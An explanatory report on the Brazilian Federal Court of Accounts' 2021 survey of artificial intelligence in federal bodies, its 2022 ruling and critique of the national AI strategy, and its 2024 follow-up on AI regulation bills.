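# The 2022 survey of AI in Brazil's federal administration by the Federal Court of Accounts

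## How the court designed its 2021 survey

In 2021 Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (Tribunal de Contas da União, or TCU), the country's supreme audit institution for federal money, surveyed how the federal administration was using artificial intelligence. Its auditors interviewed officials and outside experts, read guidance from other countries and sent an electronic questionnaire to 293 federal bodies, including ministries, universities, state companies and courts. The full court ruled on the results on 25 May 2022, in decision Acórdão 1139/2022-Plenário.

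The survey matters mostly as a baseline for 2021, which TCU wanted so that its auditors could later measure how much the use of AI had changed. The ruling turned a one-off exercise into continuing oversight. The answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and describe an administration in which generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) was not yet in common use.

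### The court and its procedures

TCU assists Congress in overseeing federal spending and, despite its name, is not part of Brazil's judiciary. Its members, called ministers, decide cases together. A collective decision is called an *acórdão*, or ruling, and *Plenário* means that the full court made it. For each case, one minister acts as rapporteur, supervising the work and presenting a reasoned vote to the others. Career auditors in specialist units investigate. Here the rapporteur was Aroldo Cedraz and the unit was Sefti, the court's information technology audit unit at the time. The published decision therefore consists of Sefti's report, Cedraz's vote and the ruling.

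TCU audits those who handle federal money, so its power over federal bodies is undisputed, but its power over states and municipalities depends on where their funds come from. In *Acórdão de Relação 1177 de 2023* (2023), a case about signs of irregularity in public purchasing, the court applied an order only to federal bodies, partly because it could not be sure that the state and municipal contracts involved federal funds.

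The court's 2021 work was a survey (*levantamento*), although its papers use the term "audit questions" and carry the heading *levantamento de auditoria*. TCU uses surveys to learn about a subject, and its rules bar it from using them to make recommendations to the bodies examined. In TCU's *Acórdão 2564/2022* (2022), on remote work in the federal civil service, the stated aim of the survey was a preliminary diagnosis. In an audit (*auditoria*), auditors test what a body has done against a standard, such as a law or a performance target, and the court can tell the body what to correct. In a follow-up (*acompanhamento*), auditors watch a policy or activity over a period and can report in stages. In its later follow-up on AI, TCU (2024) examined the national AI strategy and related bills in one stage and left the strategy's implementation for another.

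### Origin and questions

Sefti proposed the survey, and Cedraz authorised it by an order of 10 February 2021. Sefti was then studying emerging technologies one by one, and in 2021 Cedraz was also rapporteur for its work on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. According to the full technical report (TCU, 2022), a team of five worked on the survey from 1 March to 10 September 2021. The team worked remotely throughout.

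It set itself six questions:

1. What are the main AI technologies, and how could the federal administration benefit from them?
2. How does the federal administration use AI now?
3. Which obstacles and risks should managers consider when they introduce it?
4. How far has the national AI strategy advanced, and what are its risks and opportunities?
5. Which methods could auditors use to examine government AI systems?
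6. How could AI support the work of auditing itself?

The team included the question about the strategy because Cedraz had told them to. The science and technology ministry issued the strategy while the survey was under way.

### How the team gathered its evidence

The auditors started with a planning matrix, the table in which TCU teams set out their questions and the evidence they need for each. They showed a draft to specialists, who suggested changes to the questions and pointed out organisations with significant AI work in Brazil. The auditors then interviewed public managers to find out how their offices were using AI. They also interviewed academics and people from private companies. For the systems they chose to profile, they recorded details such as the kind of learning, the inputs and outputs, the origin of the training data, the algorithms and the stage of development.

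The team drew much of its general material from foreign sources. It took its definitions of AI and machine learning from the OECD and its list of points for managers to consider from the British government's guide to AI in the public sector. It also reviewed existing audit frameworks, including one from the US Government Accountability Office, TCU's American counterpart.

The questionnaire supplied the evidence on present use and on obstacles. Two earlier studies, by Transparência Brasil and the Fundação Getulio Vargas, had already counted AI tools in parts of the public sector, so Sefti asked instead about each body's maturity, its staff's skills and how it developed its systems. An optional part had some two dozen technical questions about individual systems. Among other things, it asked whether anyone had done a cost-benefit study, where the training data came from, and whether the developers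 had checked the data for bias, planned for a decline in the model's performance over time, or had the model audited.

TCU wrote to the organisations it considered within its scope rather than to a random sample, and the composition of that group affects every percentage in the results. Federal universities and federal institutes of education make up about a third of the 293 recipients on TCU's published list. Regional courts make up nearly a fifth (27 electoral courts, 24 labour courts and five federal courts). The stated scope was all three branches of government, but the list includes no legislative body and omits the Supreme Federal Court and the Superior Court of Justice. The team covered the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, by interview.

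By the deadline 263 bodies had answered, a response rate of about 90%. TCU's two-page summary, *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*, gives 263 as the number of bodies that provided information by questionnaire and interview together. In the full report, 263 is the number of questionnaires returned on time, and the interviews with other organisations are additional. TCU lists the difficulty of getting answers from everyone among the limits of the work, but the 30 missing bodies are only a tenth of the total. Even if all of them had given the same answer, no overall percentage could have moved by more than about ten points.

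A more serious limitation is that the survey counts each body once, whatever its size. A reply from Petrobras, the national oil company, has the same weight as one from the regional electoral court of Acre, a small state in the Amazon. The share of bodies that use AI is therefore a poor guide to how many civil servants work with it or how many citizens it affects.

### The maturity scale

To place the bodies on a common scale, the team adapted a model that Gartner, an American research and advisory company, had published on 18 March 2020. Gartner's model has five levels, and even the lowest describes organizations with some interest in AI. After reading the answers, the team added a level 0 for bodies that neither used AI nor planned to.

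| Level | What places a body there |
|---|---|
| 0. No use | The body does not use AI and has no plans to. |
| 1. Planning | Staff talk about AI informally and speculatively. Only a small minority has tried anything. |
| 2. Experimentation | The body has first proofs of concept, perhaps in a pilot phase. An informal group may have met to share knowledge and start on common standards. |
| 3. Stabilisation | The first AI projects are in production. They have a sponsor in senior management, a budget of their own and a centre of expertise that offers specialists, good practice and technology. |
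| 4. Expansion | Every new digital project considers AI. Someone answers for each project, the business units trust the techniques, and IT operations staff maintain the systems. |
| 5. Transformation | AI is a routine part of every business process. Everyone who designs applications has training in it and understands its strengths and risks. |

The scale measures how far AI has entered an organisation's routines, not whether the systems are accurate, fair or worth their cost. Even a body at level 2, in the middle of the scale, may have nothing beyond a trial, because systems in production first appear in the description of level 3.

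The upper levels also combine several conditions. A court might have a working system and a supportive president but no separate AI budget or centre of expertise, and TCU's description of the levels contains no rule for classifying it. Differences of one level are best treated as approximate.

### What the method left out

The bodies reported on themselves, and the team tested none of the systems. Even in the interviews, which went deeper than the questionnaire, the auditors depended on what staff chose to tell them. At the Chamber of Deputies, for example, staff described a program that sends deputies' ideas for bills to the right group of legislative advisers. Staff said the program's first choice was wrong about 10% of the time, and TCU attributed that figure to them. At the National Treasury, staff declined to name some of the algorithms in a program that sorts bills by subject, citing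 contract terms on intellectual property.

All of this is normal for a survey, whose purpose is to find out what exists, but it means the answers could overstate or understate the use of AI. An office that wants to look modern may describe ordinary statistics as AI, while the central administration of a large university may not know what its departments are running.

According to Sefti's report, the survey also excluded systems developed by private organisations, but the report does not define this exclusion precisely. The questionnaire asked whether a body built its AI with its own staff, contracted the work out or bought a finished product. So the exclusion probably refers to AI in the private sector, in which case commercial products used by government would still count.

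Sefti defined AI narrowly, counting only machine learning. It used the OECD's definition of machine learning, in which machines learn from historical data to make predictions in new situations, without explicit instructions from a person. Sefti was studying emerging technologies, so it excluded rule-based systems, also known as expert systems, which it considered too old to qualify. In these systems, people write the rules in advance. For example, a spam filter that learns from thousands of sorted messages would count as AI, but not one that blocks any message containing a word from a fixed list.

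Cedraz, the rapporteur, accepted the decision to limit the survey to machine learning, but with reservations. In the vote, Cedraz divides the history of AI into three eras: symbolic systems from 1956 to 1974, expert systems in two periods between 1980 and 2011, and machine learning since then. Cedraz wrote that covering only machine learning was consistent with Sefti's programme and had let the team study the techniques in some depth. But many public bodies use rule-based AI, Cedraz added, and even simple applications of it can make government markedly more efficient, so the court would need a broader assessment in future that covered all three eras.

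The rapporteur's example was Alice (short for *Análise de Licitações e Editais*, analysis of tenders and tender notices), one of TCU's own programs. It collects federal tender notices on the day of publication, searches them for signs of irregularity and alerts auditors. The federal comptroller's office developed the first version in 2014 and later gave TCU the code. Cedraz calls Alice rule-based, which would exclude it from the survey even though it is one of the court's best-known AI tools.

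In Sefti's appendices, however, TCU lists Alice as a machine-learning system, with one algorithm that estimates the value of a tender and another that sorts tenders by type of purchase. According to the appendix entry on an add-on to Alice, the program originally found suspicious passages with regular expressions, which are search patterns that a programmer writes by hand. This partly explains the disagreement, since both descriptions can be right for different parts of the program. The distinction matters less outside the court. Pacheco (2023), in *A utilização de inteligência artificial no controle da Administração Pública*, analyses Alice simply as artificial intelligence.

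If the court's own auditors and the rapporteur could classify Alice differently, the 263 bodies that answered may well have interpreted the definition differently too. The definition also makes the survey harder to use as a baseline, because the ruling of May 2022 extended TCU's later measurements to rule-based systems. Unless the court reports machine learning separately, a new count will tend to be higher than the 2021 count even where nothing has changed.

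## What the survey found about AI use in 2021

In 2021, 28% of the federal bodies that answered TCU's questionnaire used AI. Another 45% answered "not yet", and 27% had no plans to use it. Most of the systems helped officials with internal work, and the courts were ahead of the rest of the administration. The main obstacle was a shortage of people who understood the technology.

### How many bodies used AI

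The 28% comes from a direct question about use. Sefti also placed each of the 263 bodies on its maturity scale of 0 to 5. It put 100 at level 0 and 88 at level 1, where staff do little more than talk about AI. The other 75 were at levels 2 to 4, where bodies have at least begun trials, and none reached level 5.

| Position | Direct question | Maturity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Using or trying AI | 28% (about 74 bodies) | 75 bodies at levels 2 to 4 (29%) |
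| Not using it yet | 45% (about 118) | 88 at level 1 (33%) |
| No plans | 27% (about 71) | 100 at level 0 (38%) |

The two measures agree on the users to within one or two bodies, but they classify the non-users differently. About 71 bodies told the court that they had no plans, but Sefti put 100 at level 0, which it defined by the absence of plans. Some 30 of those at level 0 must therefore have answered "not yet". Sefti does not explain the difference. Perhaps bodies found "not yet" an easy answer because it committed them to nothing.

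Cedraz took the 45% as a sign that those bodies intended to adopt AI. The maturity results support this for at most 88 bodies, a third of the total. If an auditor compared the share of bodies answering "no plans" in a later survey with the share at level 0 in this one, they would find a fall of 11 points even if nothing had changed.

Cedraz wrote that at least 75 federal organisations were actively using AI when the survey ended in September 2021. That number includes every organisation at level 2, which requires only a pilot, so "using AI" overstates what some of them were doing.

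### Who built the systems

Of the 75 bodies, 49 developed AI with their own staff, 14 used contractors and 12 bought ready-made products. In its two-page summary, TCU states that in-house teams developed 65% of the AI systems, but that figure is the share of bodies (49 of 75). The share of systems could be quite different, because each body counts once regardless of how many systems it has.

Of the 49 bodies that built their own AI systems, 39 had at most five people with knowledge of AI. Sefti's wording could also mean 39 of all 75 bodies, but Cedraz puts the share at 80%, which fits only the 49. In almost every project that Sefti came across, a few employees had started the work with knowledge they had gained elsewhere, before their employer offered any training. A body that relies on so few people can lose the ability to maintain a system when one or two of them leave.

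Of the 163 bodies at levels 1 to 4, only 32 had a training plan for developing and maintaining AI, and only 48 were considering requiring AI knowledge in their next public recruitment. Sefti also found that 48% had given no internal AI training.

Twenty-nine bodies gave details of their purchases. Most had bought infrastructure and left the development to their own employees. The health ministry and Incra, the land reform agency, instead used a "technological order" (*encomenda tecnológica*), a form of contract in which the government pays for research and development because no finished product meets its need. A regional labour court and Capes, the agency that oversees postgraduate education, had obtained prototypes from outside programmers by holding hackathons, which are short programming competitions.

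### Why other bodies held back

A shortage of skills was the main obstacle for both the 100 bodies at level 0 and the 163 above it. Sefti also drew attention to a second obstacle among the 100, which was that they did not know what AI could do for them or what they would gain from it. Sefti pointed out that a body without specialists can hire a contractor or buy a product. The second obstacle may be harder to remove, because managers who see no use for AI have no reason to do either.

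Cedraz thought the second obstacle, a lack of awareness, suggested a gap among leaders as well as the workforce. This is plausible, since leaders set priorities and budgets, but the survey did not test what leaders knew. Cedraz also applied the finding about awareness to all 188 bodies at levels 0 and 1, whereas Sefti's report ties it to the 100 at level 0. Some of those bodies may have had a sound reason to wait, such as too little data or too few repetitive tasks to justify a system.

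Cedraz also feared, from experience rather than from the questionnaire, that public managers' fear of risk would delay AI in government, as it had long delayed cloud computing and agile methods (developing software in short cycles). Budget limits made such delays more harmful, because recruiting trained staff through new public examinations had become rare.

The evidence for what government would gain from AI was weak. Sefti and Cedraz both cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could save US federal employees between 96.7 million and 1.2 billion hours a year. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, and the estimate is not for Brazil. The Brazilian bodies reported faster routine work, lower costs, better use of staff and quicker replies to the public, but Sefti's report gives no figures for these benefits.

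### What the systems did

The courts led in the use of AI, followed by internal administration and by oversight work such as auditing and inspection. Sefti concluded that most systems improved internal processes and did not serve citizens directly. It considered this a natural response to shrinking staff, though it saw room for more services to the public. Cedraz agreed that internal use was not a problem in itself, but wanted leaders to look for applications that would improve and speed up public services.

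Language processing was so common because of the courts' work. Courts receive many documents, many of them about similar disputes, and software that classifies text saves their staff a lot of reading. Other bodies used language processing in chatbots. Auditors and inspectors relied more on predictive models, which estimate the likelihood of an outcome from past records.

Most of the technology was conventional even for 2021. Bodies reported 59 systems that used traditional supervised learning, in which an algorithm such as a decision tree learns from examples labelled with the right answer. They also reported 32 systems that used advanced language processing and 31 that used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. Another 32 used unsupervised learning to find groups or patterns in data without labelled examples, and 15 used reinforcement learning, in which a program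 learns by trial and error.

These counts include systems still being developed or tested. They also overlap, because one system can combine several techniques and much advanced language processing is deep learning. Adding them up would overstate the number of systems.

The examples that Sefti chose from the federal administration mostly sorted, matched or extracted information, so the language category should not be confused with the chatbots that came into general use after ChatGPT. Text generators already existed, however. In an appendix to the full technical report, TCU (2022) describes GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and the ethical concerns about how closely its writing resembled a person's.

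### Two systems in detail

Sefti presented ten examples of AI use. It picked them to spread successful ideas between public bodies, so they are not a representative sample. Most of the systems did internal work. One, at the metrology institute, checked that inspectors' photographs of equipment for transporting dangerous goods were complete, and detected copied images. The clearest exception was TCU's own chatbot, Zello, which answered citizens' questions and issued certificates.

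The Superior Labour Court, the highest court for employment disputes, uses its Bem-te-vi program to manage pending cases. A predictive model sorts the cases, and the program sends each one to an analyst based on the result. It also generates templates for the analyst's work. Sakai, Galdino and Burg (2021), in *Governance Recommendations*, a study for the civil society organisation Transparência Brasil, add that Bem-te-vi predicts how cases will move through the judges' offices. They warn that it could affect access to justice and due process if it automated decisions that a person should make, but they do not report that it had done so.

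Aneel, the electricity regulator, uses its Águia program to monitor the construction of solar power plants from satellite images. The program detects the start of building work and the installation of the panels. Inspectors see the images and results on dashboards and make the decision themselves. They can compare the results with the images, so Águia's mistakes should be fairly easy to catch, whereas there is no such simple check for sorting legal cases.

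### The 44 tools and other counts

Cedraz mistakenly wrote in the vote that the questionnaire had identified 44 AI tools, 36 for internal users and only eight for citizens. In the technical report that accompanies the vote, Sefti attributes the 44 tools to a study that Transparência Brasil carried out in 2020, before TCU's survey began.

The study confirms this. Sakai and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 319 bodies of the federal executive in September 2020 and made freedom of information requests to seven legislative and judicial bodies, including TCU. They also searched government websites for AI-related terms and checked 6,195 pages by hand. They catalogued 44 tools, with the same split of 36 and eight that Cedraz gives. The Portuguese edition, Sakai, Galdino and Burg's *Recomendações de Governança* (2020), has the same table. Its imprint gives the date as February 2020, seven months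 before the questionnaire went out, but the year is probably a misprint for 2021. In *Before the AI hype, TB's project was a pioneer in mapping technologies*, Transparência Brasil later repeated that its 2020 project had found the tools.

Bodies that answered TCU's questionnaire described 36 systems in detail, but these are not the 36 internal tools in Transparência Brasil's catalogue. Transparência Brasil's earlier total of 44 also can't be compared with TCU's results to measure change over time, because the two studies approached different groups of bodies. TCU also counted only machine learning, while Transparência Brasil used the OECD's broader definition of AI systems.

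In the vote, Cedraz also cited a count of court projects by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution, and here he attributed the numbers correctly. FGV found 63 projects: 29 in development, seven in testing and 27 in operation. About half came from state courts, which were outside TCU's federal sample, so the total is a poor measure of federal use. The count supports the finding that courts were active users of AI, but it doesn't show whether they were ahead of ministries or agencies, because FGV studied only courts.

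### How the survey treated risk

Sefti's account of risk came from existing guidance, mainly the six points for managers that it took from the British government's guide:

- **Data quality:** a system that learns from poor data will give poor results.
- **Fairness:** developers should train and test a model on relevant and accurate data, or it may treat some groups worse than others.
- **Accountability:** someone must answer for each part of what the system produces.
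- **Privacy:** the use of personal data must comply with the law, which in Brazil means the general data protection law, the LGPD.
- **Transparency:** the people affected should be able to understand how the system reached a result.
- **Cost:** building and running a system, and training staff to use it, may cost more than it saves.

Sefti added principles from the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, such as human review where a wrong prediction could do harm, and similar recommendations from Transparência Brasil. It also warned that automation could produce wrong or discriminatory decisions on a large scale.

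These findings do not measure the risks of the systems that federal bodies were running, because Sefti did not test them. In an appendix, Sefti compiled the answers to the optional technical questions, which covered 36 systems, but it did not draw any conclusion from them in the main report about how common any risk was.

Transparência Brasil went further by discussing possible harms tool by tool, but it did not measure them either. Sakai and colleagues were most concerned about 20 tools that officials used internally to support decisions. One was PalasNET, a Federal Police system for facial recognition and criminal profiling. The police had trained it on a criminal database, and Sakai and colleagues warned that unrepresentative data could produce more false matches for black and poor people. Another tool, at the Federal University of Santa Maria, predicted which students would drop out.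 If the university used the predictions to refuse financial aid, it might cause the dropouts that the tool had predicted.

These cases complicate TCU's finding that most systems did internal work, because a tool that only officials see can still affect the public. In Transparência Brasil's catalogue, 20 of the 36 internal tools supported decisions. TCU's list also missed at least one important example because it did not include the Superior Court of Justice. According to Transparência Brasil, that court had a system in 2020 that analysed each appeal and recommended a decision, but the judge made the final decision.

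## The court's review of the national AI strategy and its May 2022 ruling

Sefti also examined the national AI strategy, the *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (EBIA), and found five flaws in its design. The court sent the findings to the responsible ministry and to Congress for information only. In the same ruling, it assigned its staff further work on AI.

### The strategy

The science and technology ministry (MCTI) issued EBIA on 6 April 2021, about five weeks after Sefti's team had started work. The ministry replaced the annex containing the strategy's text in an order dated 13 July (MCTI, 2021), and Sefti reviewed the new version. To prepare EBIA, the ministry had hired consultants to study the social and economic effects of AI, compared policies in Brazil and abroad, and held an online public consultation from December 2019 to March 2020, which drew about 1,000 contributions.

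EBIA has six objectives:

- contribute to ethical principles for the responsible development and use of AI
- promote sustained investment in research and development
- remove barriers to innovation
- train professionals
- encourage Brazilian innovation in AI internationally
- promote cooperation between public bodies, companies and research centres

Under these objectives the ministry listed 73 "strategic actions", grouped into nine themes. Three of them (legislation and ethics, governance, and international matters) apply across the other six: digital education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, industry, government, and public security. Many of the actions are open-ended. For example, Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report from the committee that oversees the strategy, lists an action to require ethical AI in public tenders.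 The ministry's example was a limit on false matches by facial recognition systems, but it gave no figure.

### How Sefti judged it

MCTI describes EBIA as a public policy, so Sefti used the framework that TCU applies to public policies in general. It has seven blocks:

1. diagnosis of the problem and its place on the public agenda
2. analysis of alternatives and the decision
3. design of the policy and its adoption in a legal instrument
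4. governance and management structures
5. budget and finance
6. operation and monitoring
7. evaluation

Sefti applied only blocks 1 to 4 because EBIA was too new to have produced its full effects. Block 4 includes plans for monitoring and evaluation, so the auditors could check whether the ministry had designed a system for this, but not how well it worked. None of the five findings deals with block 2.

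The auditors relied on the strategy's text, the consultants' study and a questionnaire in which MCTI assessed its own work. They had trouble getting more information. In 2020 the government had re-created a separate communications ministry, and several officials responsible for drafting EBIA had moved there. This may partly explain why Sefti recorded the cause of all five flaws as "not identified".

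### Objectives without targets

Sefti tested whether the objectives were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (the SMART model). It accepted that they were relevant but found that they failed the other four criteria. The objective "Remove barriers to innovation", for example, has no list of barriers and no date. Sefti concluded that the objectives were guidelines rather than actual objectives. The ministry had also not stated which objective each action served, so it was hard to tell whether the actions matched the objectives.

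The federal government had set clearer targets in two other policies. The National Education Plan, a 2014 law, has twenty objectives that Sefti considered measurable and realistic, with deadlines. The digital government strategy for 2020 to 2022 required AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022. EBIA included this target among its 73 actions, but few of the others had a clear quantity or a final year.

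The court separately found that EBIA lacked a baseline, indicators and targets. An indicator is a measure, a baseline is its value at the start, and a target is the value a policy should reach by a certain date. EBIA contained many figures on the state of AI in Brazil, including the country's 66th place in the 2019 Global Innovation Index and the 224 postgraduate programmes in digital technologies that existed in 2016, but the ministry had not chosen any of them as indicators. If it had chosen the number of postgraduate programmes, 224 would have been the baseline, and the ministry would only have needed to set a higher number and a year as the target.

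Sefti rewrote one action, on training for teachers, to show what it wanted:

| Element | EBIA's wording | Sefti's version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Establish technology training programmes | Establish three technology training programmes |
| Subjects | Not stated | Statistics, data science and AI |
| Format | Not stated | Distance learning |
| Reach | Teachers and educators | At least 2,000 teachers and educators |
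| Deadline | None | 2023 |

With the new wording, an auditor could count the programmes and teachers at the end of 2023 to check whether the ministry had met its target, but the count would not show whether the teachers had learned anything or used it in class. Sefti wanted indicators for every stage of a policy (resources, processes, outputs, results and impacts), but its example covers only outputs. The figure of 2,000 was only an illustration, and Sefti gave no reason for choosing it.

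In the ministry's defence, the Comitê de Governança da EBIA describes the objectives as a starting point that could later lead to more specific actions, which is a reasonable way to begin in a fast-moving field. But the committee's own drafts were not much more specific. Several of its proposed indicators for AI in government have "XX" where the number should be, as in "adoption in XX services". It also proposed rewording the 12-service action to encourage the use of AI in the federal administration, with no number or date. This would have removed one of EBIA's few measurable targets. The committee's list of priorities for 2022 includes teacher training in its original wording.

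### No explicit path from actions to results

Sefti also found that the ministry had not explained how its actions would produce the results it wanted. The usual tool for this is a logical model, a diagram that connects a policy's resources and activities to its outputs, results and long-term impacts. Sefti took its standard from a guide by Ipea, the federal government's economic research institute, which recommends a chain of the form "if we do this, then that will follow, which will lead to this impact". Each link in the chain is an assumption that someone could check. For teacher training, the chain might be that if teachers learn data science, more pupils will study it at school, which will lead to more specialists in the workforce.

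The ministry also had not used a formal method to identify the problems, such as a problem tree, which sets out a central problem with its causes and consequences. Sefti therefore could not tell whether the figures in EBIA were the right ones or were sufficient.

Sefti called these failings "formal", and they are less serious than the lack of targets. The actions may still succeed without a diagram, but if they fail, it will be harder to work out which assumption was wrong.

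### Governance and monitoring

Sefti based its two remaining findings on Decree 9.203, a 2017 federal decree on public governance. It expected such a policy to define who takes part, what each participant is responsible for and how they make decisions together, but found no such structure in EBIA. It also found no formal system for monitoring and evaluation, and no end date for the actions. The German government, by contrast, had published a progress report and update two years after its 2018 AI strategy.

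MCTI replied in the self-assessment questionnaire that it would create both structures through internal rules. The order that established EBIA had already made the ministry responsible for setting up bodies to prioritise, carry out, monitor and update the actions. Sefti noted the reply but kept both findings, because the structures were not yet part of the strategy or of any formal rule.

The ministry was further along than Sefti's report suggests. According to the Comitê de Governança da EBIA, the committee first met on 7 May 2021, created nine subcommittees on 1 July, one for each theme, and approved its internal rules on 30 September. That was 20 days after Sefti's team finished work and almost eight months before the court's ruling. Sefti's discussion of governance does not mention the committee. The OECD's online entry *Governance Committee of the Brazilian AI Strategy* describes the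 committee as responsible for monitoring and evaluating EBIA. By May 2022 the finding on governance was at least partly out of date.

The extent of the committee's authority is less clear. Most of the subcommittees' coordinators came from trade associations and other organisations outside the ministries. Transparência Brasil, for example, led the subcommittee on public security. The subcommittee on AI in government postponed work on six actions until it could consult the federal secretariat for digital government.

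EBIA still lacked indicators in December 2023. According to the minutes in MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), Caroline Pereira of CGEE, a research centre for science policy, told the committee that month that this had drawn criticism, and presented possible indicators drawn from other countries. By then the science minister, Luciana Santos, had asked for a proposal to revise the strategy. The minutes do not mention TCU, so they are not evidence that its findings prompted the revision.

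TCU's documents differ on the number of flaws. Sefti's report has five findings, but Cedraz discussed only three of them in the vote, leaving out governance and monitoring. In its summary sheet, TCU combines those two, for a total of four.

### Why the court made no recommendations

Sefti closed each of the five findings with a note that it would make no recommendation. Article 13 of TCU's Resolution 315, of April 2020, bars recommendations in surveys, and the court's survey manual, *Roteiro de Levantamento* (2021), repeats the ban. According to the manual, auditors should not use a survey to judge how well a body performs, and they do not plan it to collect the evidence that formal orders would require.

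Orders (*determinações*) bind the body that receives them, whereas recommendations are advice. The manual allows an order in a survey only if the auditors come across a serious and urgent irregularity, and vague objectives in a new strategy hardly meet that standard.

The review of EBIA did not fit these rules well, because Sefti presented its findings much as it would in an audit, with criteria, evidence and effects. It even wrote that MCTI should have drafted the objectives or actions differently. This was advice in substance but had no formal status. Sefti proposed sending the report to MCTI so that the ministry could take any action it thought necessary.

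The ruling made no recommendations to the government, so descriptions of it as a set of recommendations are wrong. In his vote, Cedraz cited article 13 and declined to propose any "at this moment", which left room for recommendations later under a different procedure.

### The rapporteur's argument

Cedraz wanted TCU to encourage government to use AI and also to learn how to audit it. Cedraz argued for encouragement because budgets were tight and managers, in Cedraz's view, were too afraid of risk. Cedraz called AI one of the most promising ways to improve public services, perhaps the main one. Brazil started from a weak position, ranking 63rd of 172 countries in a 2020 index of governments' readiness for AI. Cedraz wrote that TCU's own ministers produced their votes and rulings almost entirely without AI, even though they repeated some settled decisions hundreds or thousands of times.

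Cedraz's remedy was a guide for managers that would reassure those who wanted to try AI and push the more hesitant to look for uses. This makes sense because TCU can fine officials, so a manager who knows what its auditors consider acceptable has less to fear from a new project. However, the court may later have to judge a failed system whose managers had followed its own guide, a difficulty Cedraz did not discuss.

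Cedraz expected the number of federal organisations using AI, already 75, to grow exponentially, and this was the reason given for auditing it. The survey covered only one year and could not support that forecast, but existing use was reason enough to prepare. Auditors would need to check whether systems were reliable and secure, how transparent they were, whether they used information ethically and whether their algorithms were biased.

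Sefti had reviewed six existing frameworks that could serve as a starting point, and they require very different levels of technical knowledge from auditors. The US Government Accountability Office designed its framework so that non-specialists could use it. Another, written for national audit institutions, covers machine-learning algorithms and requires knowledge of data science. Sefti concluded that TCU's staff needed a training plan, but the ruling contains no order on training.

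### What the court ordered

The full court adopted Cedraz's proposals on 25 May 2022. In its summary sheet TCU gives the date as 25 February, which must be a misprint, since Cedraz's vote mentions a Senate committee on AI regulation that started on 30 March. The orders are in items 9.1 to 9.6 of TCU's *Acórdão nº 1139/2022* (2022):

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| 9.1 | Send the ruling, report, vote and appendices to MCTI, the science and technology committees of both houses of Congress, and other interested bodies |
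| 9.2 | Lift the confidentiality of the case |
| 9.3 | Authorise Sefti to publish the combined results, preferably as summary sheets, an executive summary and an infographic |
| 9.4 | Convert the case into a follow-up |
| 9.4.1 | Periodically assess the maturity of federal bodies in using AI |
| 9.4.2 | Develop, validate and apply TCU's own method for auditing AI applications and algorithms |
| 9.4.3 | Evaluate how the government carries out EBIA and indicate any measures needed to make it effective |
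| 9.5 | Have Sefti write a guide for public managers on adopting or contracting AI |
| 9.6 | Return the case to Sefti for the next stage |

None of these items requires a ministry, agency or university to do anything. MCTI received the findings on EBIA, but the ruling did not require it to change the strategy or to reply.

Item 9.4, which converted the survey into a follow-up, had the greatest effect. Sefti had proposed closing the case once it had sent out the results, and the word *arquivamento* (closure) is still in the summary at the top of the published decision. Cedraz instead kept the case open so that the court could monitor EBIA as the government carried it out and propose adjustments. The ban on recommendations in surveys does not apply to follow-ups, so the court could now formally recommend what it had previously only been able to pass on for information.

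The maturity assessments and the audit method must cover both rule-based systems and machine learning, as Cedraz had wanted. The managers' guide is to deal with AI in general and has no such instruction. The court set no deadline for any of the work and no interval for the "periodic" assessments, although Sefti had criticised EBIA for lacking dates.

Cedraz also suggested that, once Sefti had tested its audit method on a pilot case, TCU carry out a coordinated audit, in which several of its units work to a common plan. The audit would cover the most important or critical AI systems in the federal government and the judiciary, chosen with the help of a new survey. The court did not order this audit. Its ruling requires TCU to apply the method, but does not require it to do so on this scale or to these systems.

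## What the court and others did after the ruling

In May 2022 the court gave its staff four main tasks: reassess the AI maturity of federal bodies, develop a method for auditing AI, evaluate how the government carried out EBIA, and write a guide for managers. By December 2026 the court had completed a first stage of the EBIA evaluation. It had also audited automated decisions on social security benefits, but it does not seem to have published its own method for auditing AI. Progress on the other two tasks is harder to establish.

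### The 2024 ruling on AI bills

On 3 April 2024 the full court issued Acórdão 616/2024, with Cedraz again as rapporteur. AudTI, the technology audit unit that had replaced Sefti, did the work under the order to evaluate EBIA, but in this first stage it examined how bills in Congress might help or hinder the strategy. In the technical report, TCU left for a later stage both the government's progress with EBIA and the five flaws that Sefti had found.

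AudTI relied on documents and interviews. It compared regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and met officials from MCTI, the federal Digital Government Secretariat and TCU's own AI unit. It concentrated on two bills that take different approaches:

- **Bill 21/2020**, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021, sets out general principles and leaves most regulation to the authorities in each sector.
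- **Bill 2338/2023** came from a Senate committee of jurists. It bans uses of AI that pose an excessive risk and places strict duties on high-risk systems. It also gives people the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to ask for human supervision.

In TCU's *Primeira etapa do acompanhamento da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, a summary of the ruling, the court lists nine risks of "unbalanced" regulation:

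1. dependence on imported technology if AI development in Brazil stops
2. barriers for start-ups and small companies
3. less competitive Brazilian products and services abroad
4. monopolies or oligopolies
5. difficulty in keeping AI specialists
6. generic definitions that affect unrelated fields and simpler sectors
7. copyright rules that prevent AI development
8. less innovation in the public and private sectors
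9. obstacles to digital government and better public services

The court sent the decision and the report to the relevant public bodies and congressional committees. It made no specific recommendations on the risks, although it could have done so in a follow-up.

### How convincing the warnings were

AudTI's best argument concerned the text of bill 2338/2023, much of which the jurists had borrowed from a European proposal that was still changing. The European text concentrated on high-risk systems, whereas the Brazilian bill imposed governance duties on every AI system from the design stage. European legislators had also proposed exempting scientific research and testing before a product went on sale, but the Brazilian bill had no such exemption. A university laboratory or a small company could therefore have faced legal duties long before it had anything to sell.

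AudTI also warned about copyright. Another bill, 4025/2023, would have required an author's express permission before anyone used a work to train AI. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, so AudTI feared that they would stop training in Brazil and that the country would import foreign models instead. That would be a real loss, but Congress would have to weigh it against authors' interests.

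The other warnings are weaker. Several of the nine risks repeat the claim that heavy regulation slows innovation, so the list contains fewer than nine separate arguments. AudTI also wrote that more detailed regulation goes with greater obstacles to innovation, but it supported this by comparing styles of regulation and gave no figures on investment or output.

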